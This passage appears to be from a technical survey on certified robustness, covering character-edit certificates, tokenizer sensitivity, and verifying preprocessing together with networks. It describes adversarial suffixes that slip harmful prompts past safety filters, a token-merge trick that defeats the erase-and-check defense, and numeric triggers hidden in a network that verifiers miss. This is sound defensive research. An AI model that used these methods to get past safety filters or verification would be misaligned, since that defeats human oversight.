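LipsLev, the method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, gives every character its own vector and uses no tokenizer. Its theorem gives a bound G on how much one character edit can change the classifier's margin M, which is the score of the top label minus that of a rival. No text within M/G edits can therefore give the rival a higher score than the top label. For example, if M = 2.6 and G = 1, the prediction is certified against up to two edits.

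The number G is a *Lipschitz constant*, which limits how much a function can amplify a change in its input. LipsLev computes one for each layer and multiplies them. This requires a distance that can also be used after the first layer, where the text has become a sequence of vectors. The ERP distance aligns two such sequences, then adds the lengths of the unmatched vectors to the differences between the matched ones. It can be set up to equal the edit distance on the original characters.

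Ordinary training makes the constants far too large for certification. On SST-2, one such network was 87.2% accurate but had G = 129, so certifying a sentence against a single edit would require a margin of 129, which no sentence had. Dividing each layer's output by its constant forces G down to 1. This made 7.2% of the sentences certifiable at one edit but reduced accuracy to 66.6%, compared with 55.7% for always giving the same answer.

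The main results, in percent, are for the training variant with the highest verified accuracy at one edit. "Exact" means the researchers ran the model on every text one edit away.

| Texts | Accuracy | Exact, one edit | LipsLev, one edit | LipsLev, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.80 | 62.07 | 38.80 | 13.93 |
| SST-2 | 69.69 | 45.22 | 18.69 | 1.83 |
| Fake-News | 98.00 | 92.00 | 91.33 | 75.33 |
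| IMDB | 74.57 | 67.43 | 31.37 | 5.90 |

LipsLev fails to certify many robust texts, but it takes about 0.01 seconds per news item instead of 29. The Fake-News figures are based on 50 articles, compared with up to 1,000 texts in the other collections. Longer texts were easier to certify, perhaps because one character matters less in a longer text. On AG-News, verified items averaged 259 characters and unverified ones 228.

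### Word certificates converted to characters

A robustness certificate for word edits also implies one for character edits. An edit inside a word changes only that word. Inserting a space splits a word, which takes one substitution and one insertion, and removing a space joins two words, which also takes two word edits. Each character edit therefore causes at most two word edits, so a certified radius of r word edits covers at least r/2 character edits, rounded down.

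On AG-News, CERT-ED's median radius of two means that at least half of its predictions stay the same under any single-character edit. At most 6.67% of the predictions are wrong, so at least 43% of the articles are both correctly classified and certified against one character edit. LipsLev certifies 38.80% of a smaller sample. CERT-ED's word-level certificate thus compares well with LipsLev's even for character edits, and it uses an ordinary subword model that is almost 20 points more accurate. However, CERT-ED's certificate holds only with high probability and needs thousands of runs of a much larger model for each text.

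### How far one character spreads through the tokens

Certificates that count tokens need a different conversion. Let g be the largest number of token edits that one character edit can cause. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the standard rule that such constants multiply when functions are composed, and it carries over to edit distance. With edit distance, the mismatch m between two tokenizers gets a value as well. It is the edit distance between the token sequences that P and P' produce from the reference text. If the certificate allows k token edits, the label survives c character edits whenever

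c ≤ (k − m)/g,

which is the transfer condition for text.

Examples from the last section show how quickly m uses up a radius. A duplicated start token counts as one edit, Mistral's faulty splitting of a quoted "The" counts as two, and an extra line break after each of five chat replies counts as five.

For the toy vocabulary, g is 5. The worst case puts the invisible character directly after the l, which leaves the tokens l, the invisible character, o, w and er. Even if P and P' are identical, a certificate must allow at least five token edits to cover every single-character edit.

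In 2025, Abad Rocamora and colleagues identified the lack of a Lipschitz constant for tokenizers as an obstacle to certifying modern models. Nidhögg (2026), in *The Left Ripple of Byte-Pair Encoding*, gives bounds for one stage of tokenization, the merge list. The bounds hold when every merge that builds a piece comes before the merges that use it, as in lists learned from pair counts. The paper is a preprint by a single author, who checked many of the results by running programs on small vocabularies.

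If no merge joins two copies of the same token, g is at most 1 + 3n/2 for a list of n merges, with the fraction rounded up. For the toy vocabulary, this bound is 7 and the true value is 5.

Merges that join a token to a copy of itself can spread a change much further. Suppose a list joins a + a, then aa + aa, then aaaa + aaaa. Seven a's become three tokens, with lengths of 4, 2 and 1, while eight a's become one token. The extra letter sets off a chain of merges, like carrying when you add 1 to 0111 in binary. With such merges, the worst g among all lists of n merges grows roughly with the square of n, and for long lists it is between n²/10 and n²/2.

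GPT-2's merge list has 50,000 merges, 244 of which can join a token to its copy. With these numbers, the formula in Nidhögg gives an upper bound of about 12.3 million token edits for one changed byte. The true maximum may be far lower, but a bound that exceeds the length of most texts is of no use for a certificate.

Other merge lists have no bound. One list of six merges in Nidhögg encodes aabbaabbaabb… as copies of the token aabb. Adding a b in front makes it produce copies of baab with a b left over at the end, so one added letter changes every token, however long the text is. This happens because a late merge builds a piece that an earlier merge needs, an order that training can't produce.

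### Splitting rules can stop the spread or cause it

These bounds ignore the splitting rule, which cuts text into pieces that no merge can cross. If an edit leaves the cuts in place, it can only affect one piece, and a piece of n bytes has at most n tokens. Inserting one byte into a five-letter word with a leading space therefore causes at most seven token edits, instead of 12.3 million. Nidhögg notes that pieces can be arbitrarily long, so this argument gives no fixed bound that holds for every text.

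The splitting rule alone can also turn one character edit into many token edits. Llama 3 splits digits into groups of three from the left, so 123456789123 becomes 123, 456, 789 and 123. With a 9 in front, the groups are 912, 345, 678, 912 and 3. No new group matches an old one, so if each group is one token, adding one character causes five token edits. If the same digits repeat up to a length of 300, it causes 101. No finite g therefore exists for this tokenizer, and no certificate that counts token edits can be converted into one that counts character edits for all texts.

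A team can still measure the effect on a particular text by tokenizing every variant that is one character edit away and recording the largest distance from the original tokens. For a news item, that means tokenizing at most 85,686 short strings, without running the model. If the largest distance is 4, a certificate for four token edits covers every single-character edit of that item. Doubling the distance doesn't give a bound for two character edits, since a variant may be more sensitive than the original.

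An edit can move many token boundaries while changing few tokens. The merge lists of Llama 3 and of OpenAI's cl100k and o200k vocabularies begin by joining two spaces. If that were the only merge, adding a space in front of a long run of spaces would move every later boundary within the run, but the token sequence would differ only by one token at the end of the run, so the edit distance would be 1. A certificate that compares tokens position by position would be much more sensitive than edit distance to what comes after the run.

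### Text added to a prompt

Some attacks on chat models append a string of odd-looking tokens to a harmful request so that a safety filter no longer recognizes it. In 2023, Kumar and colleagues proposed a defense called erase-and-check. To defend against appended text, it removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit d. It runs the filter on the full prompt and each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the filter flags the original request and the attacker has appended at most d tokens, one of the checked versions is that request, so erase-and-check always rejects the prompt.

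The certificate guarantees only that a harmful request stays flagged, and harmless prompts get more chances to be flagged by mistake. To cover up to 20 tokens added at the end of a prompt, the filter runs 21 times. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the number of runs grows fast, and covering two insertions in a 100-token prompt takes 5,051 runs.

This guarantee does not cover the tokenizer, because the theorem assumes that removing the added tokens leaves the original tokens intact. Suppose the request ends in "low" and the attacker appends "er", which the toy vocabulary merges into the single token "lower". Removing that token also removes "low", so the filter never receives the original request.

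Appended text can change only the tokens near the end of a prompt. Berglund and van der Merwe proved in 2023 that, for a properly ordered merge list, the number of tokens changed is at most the number of merges, which would be 50,000 for GPT-2. Nidhögg computes a much smaller limit for GPT-2's merge list without its splitting rule, where text appended later cannot change a token once 119 bytes follow it.

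Erasing characters instead of tokens would remove the problem. One of the shortened strings would then be the original request, and the filter would tokenize it as it would have without the attack. Covering 20 added tokens would take about 81 filter runs instead of 21, assuming four characters per token.

### What each remedy costs

Unicode normalization is the simplest change, since it adds one library call before the tokenizer and doesn't alter the model. Switching between equivalent spellings then no longer changes any tokens. But normalization doesn't correct typing errors, and NFKC doesn't remove the zero-width space in "lower". It can also turn one edit into many. NFKC expands one Arabic ligature, which represents a whole phrase, into 18 characters, so inserting it could count as 18 character edits against a certificate's limit. Lowercasing usually replaces one character with one, but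 in Unicode a capital İ can become two.

A robust encoding gives a word and its likely misspellings the same code. If every permitted typo leads to that code, the model's input doesn't change, and the certificate holds without any analysis of the network. But real words can also be one edit apart, so an encoding that ignores every single-character edit can't distinguish "lower" from "lover". "Lover" is also one edit from "cover", so all three words get the same code, and chains like this can merge large parts of the vocabulary.

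Models that read characters or bytes avoid the tokenizer but have to be trained from scratch. If a token averages four characters, the sequence becomes four times as long, and the part of a transformer that compares every position with every other needs 16 times as much computation. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also point out that transformers do poorly on a standard character-level test with film reviews. A character takes up to four bytes in UTF-8, so a certificate for a byte-level model needs a radius of four byte edits to cover one character edit.

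Smoothing over raw characters requires no change to the tokenizer or the model's design. Huang and colleagues note that their theorem also works when each character counts as a unit. By their formula, certifying one edit with a unanimous vote requires deleting at least half of the characters, and certifying three requires deleting 79%. Removing about half of the characters from "shares fell sharply" can leave "sae fl hry". A classifier might still learn to recognize some topics from such fragments, but a nearly unanimous vote seems very unlikely on short texts.

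Deleting whole words leaves the remaining ones readable, so word-level smoothing looks like the better choice for most classifiers, even though converting its guarantee to characters loses a factor of two. Its main drawback is computing time, which grows with the size of the model, and 4,000 runs per text would take a lot of computation for a large language model. A majority vote also needs a small set of possible answers, so the method suits a filter that labels prompts as harmful or harmless much better than a chat model, which can phrase the same reply in many ways.

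LipsLev's approach has a further difficulty with such models because attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates each token to the others, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its usual form. Even if the tokenizer had a small g, the method would therefore give no radius unless the team changed the attention layers or bounded their Lipschitz constant only near the text being certified.

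## Including preprocessing in the verified model

The transfer condition leaves preprocessing outside the proof and accounts for it afterward by subtracting the mismatch m and dividing by the gain g. A team can instead verify the preprocessing and the network together, so the proof starts from sensor readings or pixel values. Smoothing by word deletion already does this for text, because the tokenizer runs inside the certified classifier. If the verifier works through the network's arithmetic, someone has to write the preprocessing in a form it can analyze. As before, figures without a named source are calculations.

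### The embedding gap

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, divide a system into four parts. An *embedding function* e turns real-world quantities into a vector, which is the role of P in image pipelines. The network f computes another vector from it. An *unembedding function* u turns that vector back into something meaningful, such as a steering command, and an ordinary program s acts on it. A safety proof for the whole system then needs three results:

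- The program s is safe with any component that meets a requirement Φ, stated in real-world units.
- For any network g that meets a requirement Ξ, stated about vectors, the combination u(g(e(x))) meets Φ.
- The trained network f meets Ξ.

Interactive theorem provers, which check proofs written by a person, suit the result about s, and network verifiers suit the result about f. Neither suits the link from Ξ to Φ. Verifiers aren't built to analyze arbitrary code in e and u, and theorem provers would require the user to write out Ξ by hand, which can involve tens of thousands of numbers without units. The embedding gap is the lack of a practical way to prove this link.

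Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of an input that is either "yes" or "no", stored as 1 or 0. A query can list the two cases, but every such choice greatly increases the computation needed for verification. People therefore usually allow the whole interval from 0 to 1, which includes meaningless values such as 0.97. An 8-bit pixel poses the same problem with 256 values instead of two.

### A car in a crosswind

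Vehicle is a specification language with a compiler. The user states Φ in real-world units and includes the normalization function in the specification. The compiler then derives Ξ.

Daggitt and colleagues demonstrate it on a car driving along a straight road 6 meters wide. At each time step, a network receives the current and the previous sensor reading of the car's distance from the center line and returns a change in sideways velocity. The car should never leave the road if the wind shifts by at most 1 unit per step and the sensor is off by at most 0.25 meters. A proof in Agda, an interactive theorem prover, reduces this to a condition on the network's output c. Whenever the current reading x and the previous reading y both lie between −3.25 and 3.25 meters, it must be true that

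−1.25 < c + 2x − y < 1.25.

The network expects inputs between 0 and 1, so the specification applies the function (x + 4)/8 to each reading first. If a and b are the normalized readings, then x = 8a − 4 and y = 8b − 4. The compiler substitutes these expressions, which turns the range of readings into 0.09375 to 0.90625 and the condition into

2.75 < c + 16a − 8b < 5.25.

Vehicle passes this to Marabou, a network verifier, as two queries, one for an output that breaks the upper limit and one for an output that breaks the lower limit. If Marabou finds neither, the condition in meters holds. If it finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts the counterexample back into sensor readings, which an engineer can interpret.

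The proof covers the normalization in the specification, but nothing guarantees that the car's code uses the same formula. Suppose the code computes (x + 3)/6 instead. At a current reading of 1 meter and a previous one of 0.5, the network receives the numbers that the specification assigns to 1.33 and 0.67 meters. The proof allows an output of −3 for the specification's readings, but the output for the actual readings must be between −2.75 and −0.25.

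Vehicle stores a hash of the network file, and the Agda proof fails if the file no longer matches. This check would not detect a change to the car's own normalization code, because the network file's hash would stay the same.

Vehicle can only compile what the verifier behind it supports. Marabou accepts linear constraints, so the compiler rejects nonlinear specifications and reports where the nonlinearity arises. According to Daggitt and colleagues, the method is also hard to apply to computer vision, which lacks clear criteria for correctness. That objection applies to statements such as "this picture shows a pedestrian", not to robustness around a given picture. Cordeiro and colleagues give a Vehicle specification of robustness for 28-by-28-pixel digits that limits the change to each pixel and keeps altered pixels between 0 and 1. Since pixel normalization is linear, a specification could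 also take brightness levels as input and include the ImageNet normalization constants.

Cordeiro and colleagues compare eight existing tools and credit only Vehicle with addressing the embedding gap. Two of these researchers also develop Vehicle, but most of the other tools listed do start from vectors.

### Exporting the result to other theorem provers

The 2025 version of Vehicle could export its results only to Agda, which lacks much of the mathematics needed for physical systems. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, added exports to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Each export takes fewer than 1,000 lines of code, compared with about 64,000 for Vehicle's links to training and verification tools. They proved the car safe in all four provers.

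They then used Rocq for a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. The network has five inputs, including the drug's current concentration and the patient's weight. The proof shows that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the device gives. The proof relies on a simplified model of the body as a single compartment, so it shows that the method works on continuous dynamics but doesn't establish that a real device would be safe.

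Importing such a result into a theorem prover requires trusting the Vehicle compiler and the network verifier. Daggitt and colleagues consider the risk of a mismatch low because the language is small. Agda and Rocq can also check the stored hashes, but the exports to Isabelle/HOL and Imandra don't support this yet.

The car specification in the 2026 paper leaves out the normalization function and gives the network readings in meters. This is correct for a network trained on meters. A network trained on values from 0 to 1 would probably fail the check, which would reveal the missing normalization. Checking a robustness property doesn't protect against such errors, because wrong preprocessing, such as dividing by 255 twice, can make the property easier to prove.

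### Folding the linear steps

Vehicle rewrites the property to fit the network's inputs. *Folding* instead expresses the preprocessing as network layers, so any verifier that supports those layers can analyze it.

Suppose neuron i in the first layer computes Σⱼ Wᵢⱼzⱼ + bᵢ from normalized values zⱼ = (uⱼ − μⱼ)/sⱼ. Substituting this formula gives a layer that takes the pixel values uⱼ directly, with new weights and a new bias:

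W′ᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ/sⱼ and b′ᵢ = bᵢ − Σⱼ Wᵢⱼμⱼ/sⱼ.

For a neuron with one red input, a weight of 0.5 and a bias of 0.1, the new weight is 0.5/0.229 = 2.183 and the new bias is −0.959. A red value of 0.502 produces 0.137 either way. If the input is in brightness levels from 0 to 255, the new weights must also be divided by 255.

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights over the picture and usually fills missing positions beyond the border with zeros. Zero stands for the channel's mean in normalized values but for black in pixel values. A layer with normalization folded into it must fill the missing red positions with 0.485, the red channel's mean, to give correct results near the border. Keeping normalization as a separate layer avoids this problem and adds negligible work for the verifier.

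A channel swap is a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column. Folding it into the first layer reorders that layer's weights. A crop is a matrix that drops some values. A resize from one fixed size to another is the matrix A from the section on downscaling, whose entries are mostly zero. The product of these matrices is again a linear layer.

### Clipping, rounding and decoding

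Clipping to the range from 0 to 255 is piecewise linear:

clip(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 255).

Each maximum is a ReLU, the most common activation function in verified networks. For a 224-by-224 color crop, these ReLUs add 301,056 neurons, but most need no further analysis. A value that can only lie between 100 and 108, for example, passes through unchanged. The verifier has to consider separate cases only where a value might cross 0 or 255, such as a bicubic result that could lie anywhere between 250 and 258.

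Rounding jumps from one level to the next, so no combination of ReLUs reproduces it exactly. The simplest substitute adds an unknown error between −½ and ½ to every value. If a resized value x lies between 99.6 and 101.2, this error widens the range to 99.1 to 101.7, although the only possible results are 100 and 101. An integer variable k with k − ½ ≤ x ≤ k + ½ describes rounding exactly, apart from ties. However, this requires a mixed-integer solver, and 150,528 such variables, one for each resized value, would be far too many if most of them could take more than one integer value.

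Resizing is hard to fold into the model when image sizes vary, because each source size needs its own matrix. A service that accepts any width and height from 224 to 4,000 pixels accepts more than 14 million sizes. This doesn't matter for a certificate around one photograph, since changing pixel values doesn't change the size. A claim about every file the service accepts would need a proof for each size, or a rule that restricts uploads to a few camera resolutions.

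The first stage of a JPEG decoder is hard to include in the verified model because it reads a compressed stream of bits. One flipped bit can change how the decoder reads many of the following bits, so a small change to the file doesn't correspond to a small change to the picture. The later stages, which work on the recovered coefficients, are mostly linear, with rounding and clipping in between. A proof could therefore start at the JPEG coefficients, but for most purposes the decoded pixels are a more natural starting point.

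### The cost for a 12-megapixel photograph

A color photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels has 36 million values, 239 times as many as the 150,528 in a 224-by-224 tensor. The full matrix that maps the photograph to the tensor would have 5.4 trillion entries, but few of them are nonzero when a pipeline resizes the photograph directly to 224 by 224 pixels (see table).

| Resize | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|
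| Bilinear without antialiasing | 0.6 million |
| Bilinear with antialiasing, in a single layer | 144 million |
| Bilinear with antialiasing, rows first and then columns | 76 million |

Storing these weights is manageable, since VNN-COMP already includes a network with 138 million parameters. Bound propagation needs more memory. To bound a neuron tightly, many verifiers express it as a linear function of all the inputs, with one coefficient per input. For 1,000 neurons, the coefficients, stored as 32-bit numbers, take 0.6 gigabytes when the input is a tensor and 144 gigabytes when it is the photograph.

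### When a box around the resized picture is exact

The verifier often doesn't need the original photograph as input. Suppose each pixel may change by up to 4 levels and the pipeline averages separate blocks. No two output values share a source value, so each can vary independently. The possible resized pictures therefore fill a box exactly (apart from the gaps between 8-bit levels), and the verifier can start from that box, with 150,528 inputs. Pixels near black or white only shorten some sides of the box. To account for the pipeline's rounding, it is enough to round both ends of each interval.

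Any filter whose output pixels share no source pixels has this property, including bilinear and bicubic interpolation without antialiasing at large shrink factors. These filters are also the most exposed to image-scaling attacks. Block averaging at a whole-number factor is exact and uses every pixel.

Overlapping filters make the box too large. At a factor of 2, antialiased bilinear resizing uses the weights (1, 3, 3, 1)/8 along each axis, so neighboring outputs share two source pixels. With a limit of 4 levels per source pixel, each output can change by up to 4 levels, so the box includes a checkerboard in which outputs alternately rise and fall by 4. But raising one output also tends to raise its neighbors, and away from the borders no permitted change to the photograph produces a uniform checkerboard stronger than 1 level. A verifier that starts from the box may therefore find a counterexample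 that the photograph cannot produce, and fail to certify a picture whose label no permitted change would alter.

Folding the resize into the verified model avoids this error. A compromise that takes less computation is to use the box for all intermediate neurons and the matrix A only at the end. Bound propagation ends with a linear lower bound on the margin between two labels, written as a constant plus Σᵢ λᵢzᵢ, where the zᵢ are the resized values before normalization. If each value in the photograph changes by at most δ, this sum can fall by at most δ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of λA. For a λ with a checkerboard pattern, this is a quarter of the fall the box allows. The calculation needs one list of 36 million coefficients, or 144 megabytes, per pair of labels. If the pipeline rounds the resized picture, the bound falls by at most another ½ Σᵢ |λᵢ|.

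### Brightness, rotation and other large changes

A proof that starts from pixels can also cover changes, such as brightening a photograph by 50 levels, that move a picture far outside any certified ball but leave its content recognizable. Brightening a picture x₀ by c levels adds c to every pixel value. A folded layer can compute the brightened picture x₀ + c from the single input c, so the verifier varies one number instead of 150,528 pixel values.

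VeriVis, the tool Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) present in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, generates every distinct picture that a transformation can produce and runs the system on each, without analyzing the network. Brightness changes of up to 100 levels produce about 200 pictures. A continuous range of rotation angles also produces a finite number, because VeriVis moves each pixel to the nearest whole position, so the picture changes only when some pixel crosses the midpoint between two positions. Rotating a 224-by-224-pixel picture by up to 2 degrees in either direction produces at most 95,496 versions. On a laptop, checking the rotated versions of one picture with the image classifier VGG-19 took about 12 minutes, compared with 5 seconds for brightness.

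Pei and colleagues ran four of the checks that needed less computation on MobileNet, using 100,000 test images. Depending on the check, only 28.5% to 34.6% of the images kept their label in every version of the image, although the network's ordinary accuracy was 70.7%.

Enumeration checks the running system, including preprocessing that outsiders haven't seen. VeriVis also found violations in five commercial services. At a tenth of a cent per query, a full rotation check would have cost up to $95 per picture, so Pei and colleagues limited their tests of these services to cheaper transformations.

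The number of rotations grows roughly with the cube of the image's side length, so a 12-megapixel photograph would have about 350 million. At the measured speed, classifying them all with VGG-19 would take a month.

The guarantee also depends on rounding positions to the nearest pixel. Most image software interpolates when it rotates, so brightness values change gradually between the angles that VeriVis checks. *TSS* (Linyi Li, Maurice Weber and colleagues, 2021) extends randomized smoothing to such transformations. For rotation, it samples many angles and bounds how much the interpolated picture can change, in Euclidean distance, between neighboring samples. If the smoothed classifier gives every sampled picture the same label with a certified radius larger than that bound, the label holds for all the angles in between. TSS reached 30.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet for rotations of up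 to 30 degrees in either direction.

A deterministic alternative is to compute an interval for each interpolated pixel over a small range of angles and pass the resulting box to a verifier. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) made this fast enough to use during training. These boxes have the same weakness as those for overlapping filters, since they allow the pixels to vary separately even though one angle determines them all.

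### When the deployed arithmetic differs

Even when the verified function includes the preprocessing, production may compute that function differently. Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns exact arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns the outputs of the deployed program. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1 in exact arithmetic and in 64-bit floating point, but evaluating it from left to right in 32-bit floating point gives 0, because the 32-bit format can't store 2²⁴ + 1.

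Researchers built sums of this kind into a digit classifier as triggers for hidden behavior. Some triggers responded to numerical precision and others to the order of addition, which can depend on the hardware, the library and the number of images processed together. In PyTorch on a GPU, one altered network was 0.11% accurate when it classified images one at a time and 98.11% accurate in batches of ten.

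All ten verifier configurations in the test missed the precision trigger and the hardest of three order triggers. That order trigger fired in none of the eight deployment settings, so missing it had no consequence there, but a sound verifier would have to cover an order that could occur elsewhere. Verification by enumeration can also fail to match deployment. VeriVis classified images in batches to save time, so its results might not hold for a product that classifies them one at a time.

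When a 12-megapixel photograph is resized with antialiasing, each output value is a sum of about 957 products, and a layer that folds the resize into the network may add them in a different order from the library. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding can shift the result by at most about 0.015 of a brightness level, which an error interval easily covers. The network's own arithmetic is harder to bound, particularly if somebody else supplied the network and may have hidden a trigger in it.

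Integer addition gives the same result in any order, as long as no sum overflows. A resize with fixed-point weights is therefore easier to model exactly than a floating-point one. For floating-point networks, Szász and colleagues expect practical soundness to require strong assumptions about deployment. If the deployment environment always performs the same operations in the same order, bound propagation is sound when it follows that order and accounts for the same precision and rounding.

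### Where the proof should begin

The main argument for including preprocessing in the verified model is that it leaves less code to keep consistent by hand. If the team exports preprocessing and the network as one file and runs that file in production, nobody has to rewrite the resize step for a phone. The verified bound also applies directly to pixels, so the team doesn't have to divide it by the worst-case gain of the preprocessing.

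However, the file still needs a program to run it. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX has no formal definition of its operations, and its documentation refers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow for some details. A resize stored in ONNX could therefore behave differently in two runtimes. If the team folds the resize into the model only for the proof, and the deployed pipeline still uses the old image library, the mismatch remains.

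A separate routine is attractive mainly because it is small. A resize and a normalization may take a few hundred lines of ordinary code, which engineers can read, test for parity and analyze for their gain. Cordeiro and colleagues note that general software verifiers scale poorly to neural networks, but a short integer routine is much closer to the programs these tools were made for. The team can also keep the network's certificate when it adds a camera with another resolution, since it only has to recompute m and g. However, this approach guarantees a smaller radius when filters overlap, and a wrong gain would invalidate the claim about raw inputs.

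For a few sensor readings, folding or a Vehicle specification is clearly better because the input is small, the steps are linear, and the proof can cover every reading in the permitted range before the car is on the road. For photographs, folding normalization and channel order takes almost no extra work, so there is little reason to leave them out. Whether to fold the resize depends on the filter. With block averaging, the box gives the same result with far less computation. With overlapping filters, using the matrix only in the final bound is worth trying before a full fold.

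Unless the team has proved a property for all inputs, it has to certify each newly uploaded photograph at run time. Folding the preprocessing into the model still works in this case, and the certified radius then applies to changes in the uploaded pixels. However, verifiers such as α,β-CROWN can take too long for a service that must answer immediately.

Randomized smoothing can include a linear resize without generating independent noise at full resolution, which would take 3.6 trillion random numbers for 100,000 copies of a 12-megapixel photograph. Resized Gaussian noise is still Gaussian, with correlations that follow from the filter weights, so the program can resize the photograph once and add correlated noise to copies of the small picture. The classifier's inputs then have the same distribution as if the noise had been added before the resize, and the certified radius applies to the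 full-size photograph. This works only if the pipeline doesn't round or clip between the resize and the noise, and it still requires 100,000 runs of the network for each upload.
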